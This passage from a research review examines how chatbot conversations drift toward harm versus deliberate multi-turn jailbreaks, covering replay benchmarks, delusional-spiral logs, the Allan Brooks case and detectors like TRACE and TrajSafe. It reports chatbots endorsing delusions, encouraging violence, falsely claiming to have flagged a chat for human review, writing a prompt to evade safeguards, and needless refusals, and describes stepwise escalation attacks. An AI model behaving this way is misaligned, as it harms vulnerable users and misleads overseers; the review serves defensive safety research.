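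Creo and colleagues defined a jailbreak by its outcome and ignored intent, which they consider too hard to measure in real logs. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if it rated only the user's text as toxic. An erotic story that a user and a model wrote together without the model refusing could therefore count as a successful jailbreak, while a polite request that obtained instructions for a poison might count as normal.

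They established that toxic conversations are about as complex as others, but deliberate escalation might still have a style of its own that these labels obscure. The same problem affects their totals. They counted 36,288 conversations, or 1.6%, as successful jailbreaks, but nobody knows how many of those users were trying to bypass safeguards.

### Replaying real conversations

A measurement that starts from real logs and tests how earlier turns contributed to the drift is still missing. *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), comes closest. It tests whether models encourage people to treat them as human, to grow attached to them or to keep talking. It includes 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule, for example by flattering the user unprompted.

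Huang and colleagues replayed these conversations on 16 models, several of them released in September 2026. At each turn, the model received the real conversation so far, including ChatGPT's original replies, and wrote its own next reply. A judge model checked whether that reply broke a rule. Grok 4.7, the best performer, broke at least one rule in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% for a separate set of opening messages. Every model tested on both sets did worse on the conversations.

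Part of the gap arises because a longer conversation offers more chances to break a rule. The two sets also contain different messages. Huang and colleagues did not test the later messages without the earlier turns, so their results can't show whether those turns made the replies worse. The models' rankings are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 came fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the conversations, so a test of opening messages can poorly predict how some models behave later.

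The 229 conversations don't provide a rate either, because Huang and colleagues selected only ones in which ChatGPT had broken a rule after a good start. They also kept only small talk in English. The version of WildChat they used leaves out toxic conversations, which removes much of the material a study of sensitive subjects would need. A fuller version with restricted access includes those conversations.

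Extending this design to drift would take four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real conversations and find the sensitive requests that the model answered.
2. Keep those that came after an ordinary opening.
3. Send each request to the same version of the model many times, both cold and with its original history.
4. Judge separately whether the user had planned to get there.

The repetition in the third step is essential because real logs contain a lot of chance variation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for near-identical opening messages to the same model. In the largest sets, he found hundreds of pairs where the model refused one message and answered the other, including some pairs with identical wording. Much of this difference must come from the random sampling of words, since there were no earlier turns to explain it.

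The researcher would need to repeat each request both cold, without the earlier conversation, and in its original context. Because the researcher picks requests that the model answered in the log, a request that the model refuses half the time in any context would seem to be refused only when cold.

A strict rule would exclude most results caused by chance. With 20 replays in each condition, the researcher could count a request only if the model refuses it at least 15 times without the earlier conversation and answers it at least 15 times with it. A request with an even chance of refusal in both conditions would pass by luck about once in 2,300 tries. The rule would miss smaller effects, such as a rise in compliance from 40% to 60%.

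Where a request refers back to earlier turns, researchers could rewrite it to make sense alone and use the rewritten version in both conditions.

The procedure also has to be run on the model that originally answered. WildChat's models date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model might respond differently to a history written by an older one. A company could avoid this problem by replaying recent conversations on the model it currently runs.

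By selecting only answered requests, researchers can also find only conversations in which the earlier turns made the model more likely to answer. They miss those in which the earlier turns made it less likely to answer, as when the angry employee asks about the office car park. To find those, they would have to sample the requests that the model refused in conversation and send them without the earlier turns.

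### Judging intent separately

Several published scales could help with the fourth step, but most measure something other than planning. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a judge model reads the conversation and rates the latest user message as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) labels each conversation separately for harmful content and for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm. The worst outcomes of drift would often fall into the resulting category of harmful content without harmful intent.

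Malice and planning are different things, however. Someone who spends an evening coaxing a chatbot past its refusals for fun is escalating deliberately but doesn't want to hurt anyone, so a scale of malice could rate them as benign. Conversely, an angry person may begin a conversation innocently and come to want something harmful only partway through, which would be drift that ends in malice.

The scale that Miah and colleagues use in *TRACE* is better suited to measuring unintended drift, because it applies to the whole course of a conversation. Its four levels are no sign of harm, sensitive but credibly benign, heading towards harm, and a disguised adversarial request, which requires strong manipulation, pretence or strategic build-up. However, the judge still has to infer intent from the text alone.

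WildChat includes scrambled versions of users' internet addresses, which allowed Zhu and colleagues to link sessions by the same person. A judge could use these links to check whether someone had tried the same request in other sessions. The judge should not see the replay results, since learning that a model refuses the request without the earlier conversation could make the user look guiltier.

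### A worked estimate with invented numbers

The result of such a study would be four shares multiplied together, each a share of the conversations left after the previous one. The numbers here are invented to show the calculation.

| Share | Invented value | Conversations left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a sensitive request that the model answered | 5% | 5,000 |
| Of those, requests that followed an ordinary opening | 30% | 1,500 |
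| Of those, requests that the model usually refuses cold and usually answers warm | 10% | 150 |
| Of those, users who had no plan to get there | 80% | 120 |

rate of unplanned drift to an answer refused cold = 5% × 30% × 10% × 80% = 0.12% of conversations

The existing logs offer some guidance on the first two shares. In WildChat, 3.73% to 10.46% of user turns were flagged, which makes 5% of conversations a reasonable order of magnitude, although the flags count turns rather than conversations, mostly mark sexual content, and include messages that got no real answer. Based on the upper limit calculated earlier, at most 41% of the LMSYS conversations with a Moderation flag opened without one. Both shares would need to be counted again for instructions about weapons or drugs, which the Moderation tool's categories left out. Researchers with access to logs could do this without running any replays.

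The share of users without a plan is hard to establish, but it can't change the rate much. If no users had a plan, the rate would rise only to 0.15%. If only 40% had no plan, it would be 0.06%. The survey doesn't establish the share, because the minority who try to get past refusals may account for most of the sensitive conversations.

The third share is the least known, and no published log study has measured it. If earlier turns made the difference for 1% of the requests, the rate would be 0.012%, and at 30% it would be 0.36%. In Jordan's experiments, one benign question changed compliance with requests for usable content by somewhere between −3 and +5 points, but this is only a loose hint. Real conversations may include many more turns, and their effect could be larger or in the opposite direction.

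Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Kireyev had a model label refusals for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. At that price, screening 100,000 conversations would cost about $30, and grading 40 replays of each of the 1,500 remaining requests would add $18. Longer conversations and generating the replies would add to the cost, but the total would still be small for a company. Screening 100,000 conversations matters because, at a rate of 0.12%, 10,000 would contain only about 12 cases on average, and chance alone could make the count anything from 6 to 19.

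A small share of conversations can still affect many people. If every conversation had the same independent 0.12% risk, someone who had 100 conversations would have an 11% chance of at least one such case. But the cases probably cluster among people who often discuss sensitive subjects, so most users would have a lower chance and a few would have a much higher one.

Counting drift per conversation would also miss changes that happen over weeks or months. Huang and colleagues cite the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The complaint alleges that the teenager first used ChatGPT for homework, then began to confide in it, and eventually asked it for help with suicide. If such a change happens across many separate chats, the later ones may start on the sensitive subject, and a study that samples single conversations would record no drift.

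## Long chat records read turn by turn

A study that samples single conversations can miss a change that takes weeks, but one person's full record can capture it. The record can also show whether the user or the chatbot took each step. A chatbot can introduce the next idea, though people often describe drift as something users do. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a common pattern in delusional conversations in which a person offers an unusual or grandiose idea and the model affirms it and sometimes helps to build on it. In that pattern, the chatbot may take many of the steps after the user's first.

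### Nineteen donated logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some answered a survey open from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

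Every conversation in the study went wrong in some way. The results would be the same even if a million other people had started the same way and lost interest after ten messages. The logs can show the order of events in conversations that go wrong, but not how common those conversations are.

The records contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so the longer half of the conversations must contain more than 90% of the messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o and some were with GPT-5, though the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine participants.

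The team read samples of the logs, drafted 53 labels for what users and chatbots did, and reduced them to 28. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each label that applied to its sender, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but labels about harm needed a 9. On a test set of 560 judgements, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Some labels were much less reliable. Agreement on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

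### What came from each side

In 37.5% of their messages, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) applied the same definition of endorsing a delusion to user and chatbot messages from almost the same set. By their count, 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages endorsed a delusion.

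The chatbots therefore produced more delusional messages than the users did. Part of the gap may come from length, because a long reply has more sentences that a judge could flag. The count also doesn't show who introduced each idea.

The researchers confirmed by hand that users spoke of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred users to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. According to the paper's chart, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of those cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The main text gives 17% for encouragement, which may be an error, since it matches the chart's figure for discouragement.

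In one log, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend said he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take retribution if he still wanted to. It thereby added the next step to a violent plan that the user had introduced.

Romance is harder to attribute to one side. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This suggests the chatbot followed the user. But the usual rate is calculated from all the messages, including those about physics theories. Once a conversation is romantic, both sides will keep producing such messages, whoever began it.

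### Why romance and long conversations go together

Moore and colleagues also tested which kinds of message came before long continuations. In simplified form, their regression was:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the label, otherwise 0) + c × (position in the conversation)

Because the outcome is a logarithm, a label multiplies the expected number of remaining messages by e^b. The multiplier was more than 2 for romantic interest from either side and more than 1.5 for a chatbot misrepresenting its sentience.

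Affection may keep people talking, but someone who is lonely or already attached to a chatbot is likely both to express affection and to talk for longer. Affection may also be more common in conversations that would have been long anyway. Suppose one user has romantic chats of 400 messages and another has coding chats of 40. Halfway through, the romantic chat has 200 messages left and the coding chat has 20, even if no romantic message made the chat longer.

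Controlling for position doesn't remove this problem, because both messages are at the halfway point. The researchers' margins of error allow for messages from the same participant being related, but this doesn't remove the differences between participants. They present the result as a correlation. Testing for a cause would require randomly varying the chatbot's reply to similar affectionate messages and comparing how long people stayed.

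### How long each side's influence lasts

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the two sides. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from all the earlier messages that did:

log-odds = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the message endorses a delusion and the probability that it doesn't. One z adds up the same speaker's earlier delusional messages, and the other adds up the other speaker's. Each message counts for less as turns pass, and β sets how strongly the total affects the log-odds. The half-life in the table is the number of the affected speaker's turns before a message's influence falls by half.

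| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life | Average influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier replies had the strongest influence on average, affecting its own later replies with an average effect of 1.09, which means roughly tripling the odds (e^1.09 ≈ 3).

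If this reading is right, a user can turn a conversation towards a delusion with one message, and the chatbot then keeps it there. This would fit Jordan's proposal that a model tends to continue the policy of its previous turn. The statistics can't establish it, though. If a user spends ten turns on a mystical theory, all ten replies may endorse it because the subject stays the same, without any reply causing the next. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows dependence over time and doesn't prove causation. A more direct test would replace the chatbot's delusional replies with sober ones, keep the user's messages unchanged, and have the model write the next reply.

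The model's baselines imply that, with no earlier delusional messages, a typical participant's chatbot would endorse a delusion in about 7% of messages and the participant in about 5%, but the margins of error overlap. Human raters also disagreed with the annotation model on about a quarter of the chatbot messages it had flagged and a third of the user messages. The study therefore doesn't firmly establish which side usually endorses a delusion first.

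### How often a behaviour recurs in the next reply

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned logs from 18 participants into a test for other models. They cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages and hand-picked those that showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming a special bond with the user.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft used these windows in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) to study how behaviours recur from one reply to the next. They looked for eight "risk factors" in chatbot replies, including claims to have emotions, promises of unconditional agreement, and attachment reinforcement, in which the chatbot asks the user to stay or return for the chatbot's sake. A lightweight classifier picked out suspect replies, and a language model then had to confirm each one.

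Their analysis covers 6,237 replies in 705 conversations. (Moore and colleagues count 589 different histories in *DelusionEval* and use some of them for more than one behaviour, so the 705 may include repeats.) At least one risk factor appeared in 14.9% of replies. For each factor, Akpinar and colleagues calculated:

lift = P(factor in the next reply | factor in this reply) ÷ P(factor in any reply)

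The lift ranged from about 3.6 for claiming emotions to 7.3 for reinforcing attachment. These figures exclude encouragement to violate someone's privacy, which was too rare to measure.

A lift of 7.3 is a ratio, so the underlying probability can be modest. If attachment reinforcement appeared in 3% of all replies (an invented figure), it would appear in about 22% of replies right after another instance, so most instances would not be followed by another in the next reply.

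The lift can also be high when no reply affects the next. Suppose a behaviour appears at random in half the replies of one conversation in ten and never in the other nine. Its overall rate is 5%, but after any instance the chance of another in the next reply is 50%, a lift of 10. The researchers chose some windows to show romance and others to show violence or delusion, which could produce this pattern. The result shows that these behaviours cluster, which is useful for monitoring, but not that one instance leads to the next.

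Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating a single detection as evidence of psychological harm. An affectionate sentence in an otherwise ordinary chat may be harmless. They suggest watching for detections that repeat or occur together, though even these would describe the chatbot's behaviour and not its effect on the person. Their detectors score only the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether the user had invited each one.

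### Newer models in old conversations

*DelusionEval* tests models by giving them the original conversation up to each user message and scoring the reply they write. The next test item uses the original chatbot's reply, not the model's, so a good reply never changes the course of the conversation.

Of the original replies tested for a delusional behaviour, 86.2% showed it. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered the same messages again, the rate fell to 50.3%. Moore and colleagues expected a fall because they had picked windows in which the behaviour occurred. Differences between the original ChatGPT product and the test set-up may also have contributed. The rate for GPT-5.4, a later model, was 15.6%.

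The researchers then added more of the original conversation before the windows. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is similar to a context effect, but the test compared a short history with a long one and did not include a request with no history.

The extra messages contained more bad replies for a model to imitate, so Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic affection for the user, by about 6. They also lowered attempts to discourage harm by about 4 points, but had no clear effect on flattery or on facilitating harm.

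This is some of the best evidence that a long real conversation can make a model's later replies worse. It doesn't show that length alone is responsible, because the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations. Testing the models with an equally long history about cooking would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content. The newer models also had to continue from replies they hadn't written and might never have given.

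### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT an innocuous question about mathematics. Futurism reports that he came to believe he had discovered a new form of mathematics. The episode lasted around three weeks, according to Fortune (2025).

Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He found that ChatGPT had built up beliefs that the world's fate was in Brooks's hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. In a complaint to OpenAI, Brooks wrote that ChatGPT had also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report the security weaknesses to the US National Security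 Agency and other government bodies.

Brooks asked the opening question and kept replying, but much of the escalation came from ChatGPT. It urged him to contact government agencies, which took the conversation from discussing an idea to acting on it. ChatGPT also wrote more than a million words to his roughly 90,000, but this is weaker evidence of who led, since chatbots often give long answers to short questions.

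A test that checks only for refusals would probably have missed this. Brooks didn't have to ask for anything forbidden, and a tractor beam isn't a real hazard. The harm lay in what ChatGPT led him to believe, and there may be no single request that a tester could send in a new chat to reproduce it.

Fortune reports that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks break free of the illusion. Gemini would have had only the information Brooks chose to give it, so its answer was closer to one given without the earlier conversation. But Gemini is also a different model, so we can't tell from this episode whether the missing history made the difference.

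ChatGPT continued to mislead him afterwards. Brooks said that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, and ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he questioned this, it claimed to have triggered a flag manually. A few hours later it told him that the chat was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks had asked for the report, but ChatGPT invented the details and added to them each time he returned to the subject.

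Adler later ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed and made public. All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* reports that more than 85% of 200 messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. No one had these results at the time, but they show that existing tools could have detected the behaviour. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its products.

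A classifier that flags nearly every reply can't identify the turn at which a conversation went wrong. It might also flag many harmless chats with an agreeable model, and the published figures include no ordinary conversations for comparison. The flags would be more useful if they were rare at the start of a conversation and became common later.

Brooks's case is also not fully independent of the 19 logs, because Moore and colleagues thank him for helping to connect them with participants.

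### Stories and role-play

A story can contain sexual or violent material because the user wanted it from the start, because the chatbot's set-up encouraged it, or because the plot reached it gradually. Only the last of these is drift, but counts of explicit stories usually don't separate the three.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat, the public logs of real users from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction, based on the first three exchanges of each conversation. It labelled 195,271 conversations (34%) as fiction, and 27% of those as sexually explicit. About 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%.

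Because the labels rely on the first three exchanges, they mostly identify people who wanted explicit material early. Many users wrote long, specific prompts, and some requested nearly the same story repeatedly, sometimes for months. One person revised a time-travel romance over hours and days by pasting in a slightly altered prompt each time. A story can therefore change gradually across conversations even when each one opens with a complete request.

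Two of the study's labels give a rough idea of how many stories might have changed later on. WildChat labels a conversation "toxic" if either of its classifiers flagged any turn, however late, and 67,744 fiction conversations have that label. Only 52,231 have the early explicit label, so at least 15,513 (8% of the fiction) were flagged as toxic but not labelled explicit at the start.

Some of those stories may have turned sexual or violent later. But when compared with human readers' judgments, the explicit label caught only 69% of explicit conversations, and 84% of the conversations it marked were explicit. If those rates hold for the fiction, about 64,000 of the stories were explicit from early on, and the minimum gap falls to about 4,000. The toxic label also combines violence with sexual content and hate, so it can't be used to count how many stories became violent.

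The set-up matters more with companion apps. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on 2,123 excerpts that Reddit users had posted from real conversations with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot. The language-model judge classified 26.7% of the chatbot's replies as claiming to have a body. About 77% of these replies contained actions written between asterisks, a role-play convention, compared with 25.1% of the other replies. They also described physical contact more often (17.6% versus 2.1%).

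A user of such an app may receive physical or intimate narration without steering towards it, because the product is meant to play a companion. The excerpts can't show how often this happens, because they average fewer than four chatbot replies each and the users chose which parts to post.

Users can also create their own set-up. One participant in the delusional-spirals study, who often engaged in sexual role-play, asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. The later conversations started where the earlier ones had left off, so someone reading only one of them might think the user had sought the content from the start.

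Another participant began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. This shift happened in steps, and the participant and the chatbot may have understood the conversation differently. In *DelusionEval*, one Qwen model's written reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. One example of this reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the story.

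A reader of the transcript may not be able to tell when the user stopped treating the story as fiction. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help their annotation model distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and they still recommend checking its labels by hand.

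## How drift differs from deliberate escalation

A reader who can't tell when a user stopped treating a story as fiction will also struggle to tell whether the user planned where the story went. A plan may still show over a whole conversation, because someone who wants a particular answer has to respond somehow when the model declines to give it. The table compares drift and deliberate escalation on five points a reader could look for in a transcript.

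| Point | Deliberate escalation | Drift | Evidence about drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | The user has one from the start | The user has none, or acquires one along the way | True by definition |
| Selection of steps that work | The user drops what the model refuses and builds on what it answers | The user follows whatever seems interesting or useful | Assumed |
| Persistence after refusal | The user returns to the same request | The user may rephrase, change the subject or leave | Partly documented, in a survey |
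| Narrowing towards usable detail | The user heads for detail that someone could act on | The user may also narrow, but an explanation is often enough | Assumed, apart from constructed examples |
| Readiness to stop | The user stops after succeeding or running out of attempts | The user stops when the task is done or curiosity fades | Assumed |

Researchers have documented the features of deliberate escalation in attack programs and simulated attackers, largely because the researchers build those features in. These programs usually divide a harmful aim into steps that look harmless, adapt to each reply, and continue until they succeed or reach a limit. People who attack chatbots may be less consistent.

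Persistence is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems. In the survey of UK chatbot users, most people who had met a refusal had tried to get past one. Rewording a request after every refusal is stronger evidence than retrying once, but a stubborn person with a harmless question could also keep rewording it.

Narrowing has a similar problem, because people also learn by moving from the general to the specific, as the pupil with the chemistry homework does at every turn. Stopping is the hardest of the five to interpret. If a transcript ends after a refusal, the user may have lost interest or opened a new chat to try again. If it ends after an answer, the user has what they wanted, whether they drifted to the topic or escalated deliberately.

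### Fifty follow-ups from a persistent user

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, from September 2026, tests an extreme form of persistence. Two researchers at Ontario Tech University gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and was told to keep pursuing the original request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

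The researchers measure depth by counting messages after the opening request. Replies fall at odd depths and the user's follow-ups at even ones, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. In the short conversations, they generated two versions of every message, which produced 2,048 paths (2¹¹) by depth 11. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. For each model and request, they then sampled 2,500 conversations to depth 101 without branching.

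The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

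One chart in the paper shows the share of safe replies falling from nearly 100% at the opening to about 45% by depth 11. It covers a single run of Llama on the medical request, but the averages show much the same pattern. The first-reply figures for the short conversations are each based on only 20 replies, two from each of the ten runs. That is too few for a precise starting rate, but it hardly weakens the evidence for such a large fall in all six rows.

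The table gives the share of safe replies at each point, not the chance of getting through a whole conversation without an unsafe one, so a greater number of attempts can't by itself explain the fall. Something about the later part of these conversations made an unsafe reply more likely.

The model's replies continued to get worse even though the user's messages did not become more openly harmful. The classifier labelled many of the early messages unsafe, but the share labelled safe generally rose, and after depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above half for much of the conversation. This pattern fits the idea that the model's earlier concessions affect its later replies. A filter that reads only the latest user message could therefore miss much of the problem.

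This doesn't prove that the history caused the decline. A message such as "go on" looks safe alone but repeats the user's earlier request. The researchers make a similar point about indirect wording, and they don't claim to have separated the effects of length, repetition and the model's own earlier replies. The copy playing the user may also have strayed from its role over 50 messages, which would make its messages look safer without any change of tactics.

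The classifier adds some uncertainty, because the researchers did not check its labels against human raters. Every model ended with a lower share of safe replies on the medical request than on the weapons request, and people are most likely to disagree about what is unsafe when they judge medical replies.

These rates can't be applied to ordinary users, mainly because each conversation opens with a harmful request, which a drifting conversation would reach only at the end. The simulated user then sends 50 follow-ups, even after the model has given an unsafe answer, when a person might have stopped. Few of the real conversations in WildChat went beyond ten turns. The study also covers only two requests and three fairly small models, run without a company's other safeguards. The researchers say they wanted to show that such a decline can happen and did not estimate how common it is.

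### One full request or several smaller ones

Guo, Xu and Ritter (June 2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, come closer to comparing cold and warm requests. They gave three models the same harmful aims in two ways. Either a single message stated the whole aim, or a simulated user worked towards it over several turns, following a plan of about four steps and responding to what the model said.

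On 132 harmful test scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful content in 9.9% of cases when the harmful request came in one message and in 86.4% when it came in steps. The figures were 0.8% and 42.4% for Qwen3 4B, and 0% and 14.4% for GPT-5 mini.

Part of this gap arises because a conversation counts as harmful if any of the model's completions is harmful, so four turns offer four chances. If each turn carried the same independent risk as the single message, four turns would raise Llama's rate from 9.9% to about 34%, and Qwen's from 0.8% to about 3%. Both models' actual rates were far higher, so the extra chances explain only a minority of the increase.

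The rest of the gap isn't a context effect as this report defines it, because the conversation's final message differs from the single full request. A user who works in steps may never state the whole aim, which removes the clearest reason to refuse. The results therefore combine the effect of a hidden aim with the effect of earlier turns. Sending each conversation's final message by itself would help separate the two.

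The choice of scenarios also favours conversation. Guo and colleagues wanted tasks that need at least three steps and produce something usable, such as working code or a plan aimed at a particular target. They rewrote 242 of their 432 harmful scenarios to fit these criteria. The gap might be much smaller for harmful questions that one good answer would settle.

Of the 878 scenarios, 446 simulate users without a harmful aim and are built from questions that sound risky but deserve an answer. With no added safeguard, the three models needlessly refused in 8.9% to 21.2% of the 146 benign test conversations. But the researchers compared one message with several only for users with harmful aims. For benign users they report refusals but not harmful answers, so the study doesn't show whether someone without a harmful aim would receive more hazardous material by reaching a question gradually.

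### Software that reads the whole conversation

In both studies the researchers knew who was attacking because they had written the instructions, but a deployed system has to infer intent from the conversation alone. *TRACE*, a project by Miah and colleagues, trains a model to judge the conversation's trajectory before each reply. The project includes 600 conversations that escalate but are harmless.

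The model first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 types that include narrowing towards harmful detail and using an earlier refusal or concession to keep pushing. It then makes the best case for both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation, and scores each reading's plausibility from 1 to 10. An overall score from 1 to 5 determines whether the model answers fully, answers in general terms or declines. Considering both readings should make the model less likely to refuse just because a subject is sensitive.

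Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on 4,000 attacks produced by five attack programs, 2,400 conversations on subjects that aren't sensitive, and the 600 conversations that escalate harmlessly. To make the 600, they started with questions that sound risky but that a model should answer, then generated up to three earlier exchanges that lead step by step towards each question.

In tests with seven attack methods, attacks on the trained model succeeded on 14.5% of the harmful aims on average, compared with 74.9% for the same model without the training and 31.4% for the best competing defence. The rates were 20.0% and 19.2% for the two methods not used in training, so the model's resistance extended beyond the attacks it was trained on. The same training reduced the average success rate on Qwen3 8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

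The training caused almost no additional over-refusal on two public collections of harmless prompts that look risky. The trained model fully answered 93.3% of them, compared with 93.0% for the original model and 53.1% for the best competing defence. But these tests use single prompts, so they show that the model usually answers a sensitive question when it comes first, not whether it would answer one after a gradual escalation.

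Another result comes closer to testing that. In attack conversations, the share of turns where the model noticed at least one sign of manipulation rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh. It stayed near zero in benign conversations of several turns. If those conversations were mostly about everyday subjects, like most of the benign training data, they would have been easy to tell apart from attacks.

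The 600 escalating conversations also leave out the hardest kind of drift, in which an innocent user arrives at a question the model should not answer. The pupil's fifth chemistry question might be one of these, but all 600 conversations end with a question the model should answer. The scoring scale has no level for such a user, since the two levels that lead to a refusal cover only disguised attacks and openly harmful requests. This may not affect the reply, because the model should decline either way, but it would matter if a company used the score to decide whether to suspend someone's account.

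Guo and colleagues instead used TrajSafe, a small separate model that reads the conversation and can send the chatbot private instructions, such as to ask about the user's purpose. It cut the share of harmful conversations on Llama 3.1 8B from 86.4% to 9.9%, while raising needless refusals from 8.9% to 11.6%. Of the standard classifiers they tried, the one that reduced harm most left 29.6% of conversations harmful and raised needless refusals to 55.5%.

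One of their examples makes it less clear what TrajSafe responds to. A simulated parent wants to read a teenager's text messages in secret. Over five turns, the parent alternates between asking outright for secret access and asking for what sound like ordinary parental controls. TrajSafe intervened on the two requests for secret access and let the other three pass, which Guo and colleagues present as evidence that it tracks intent instead of keywords. But the parent's aim never changed, and the first request for secret access had already revealed it. The example is at least as consistent with TrajSafe judging how each request is framed as with it inferring what the user wants.

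The test data allow another shortcut. The harmful scenarios come from collections of harmful requests and the benign ones from a collection built to test over-refusal, so software could tell them apart partly by subject or phrasing, without considering how the conversation developed.

### Attacks paired with harmless twins

One way to remove that shortcut is to pair each attack with a harmless conversation on the same subject. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) presents a collection of 4,167 conversations in which many of the attacks are paired this way. Both conversations in a pair have the same scenario and opening set-up, then diverge as one user pursues a harmful objective and the other a safe one. Someone who looked only at the subject would do no better than chance at identifying the attack.

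The detector trained on the collection caught 78.6% of unsafe conversations in a held-out test and raised false alarms on 5.5% of benign ones. This is a respectable result on difficult material, but the labels used to calculate these percentages are uncertain. Two people independently reviewed the 182 test conversations labeled unsafe, and only 117 were judged at least partly unsafe by both.

The label also describes the assistant's behaviour, since a conversation counts as unsafe when the assistant goes along with a harmful objective. The detector reads the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, so it may be detecting harmful replies more than harmful intent. Subramanian and colleagues say that nobody should interpret the attack conversations as evidence of real users' intent.

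The detector is also meant to highlight the user's words that led to the failure. When the researchers tested this on 587 harmless conversations they had designed to contain suspicious vocabulary, it highlighted supposed evidence in 42.2% of them, slightly more than a simple method based on risky words (37.1%). If a reviewer used those highlights to judge intent, many innocent users would appear to have led the conversation to the failure deliberately.

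Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, also paired attacks with harmless conversations. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a benign conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, and three classifiers confirmed that none of its turns was harmful. The researchers' detector reads the internal state of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and estimates the risk at each turn. It then keeps a running total:

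new total = max(0, old total + risk at this turn − usual risk in benign conversations)

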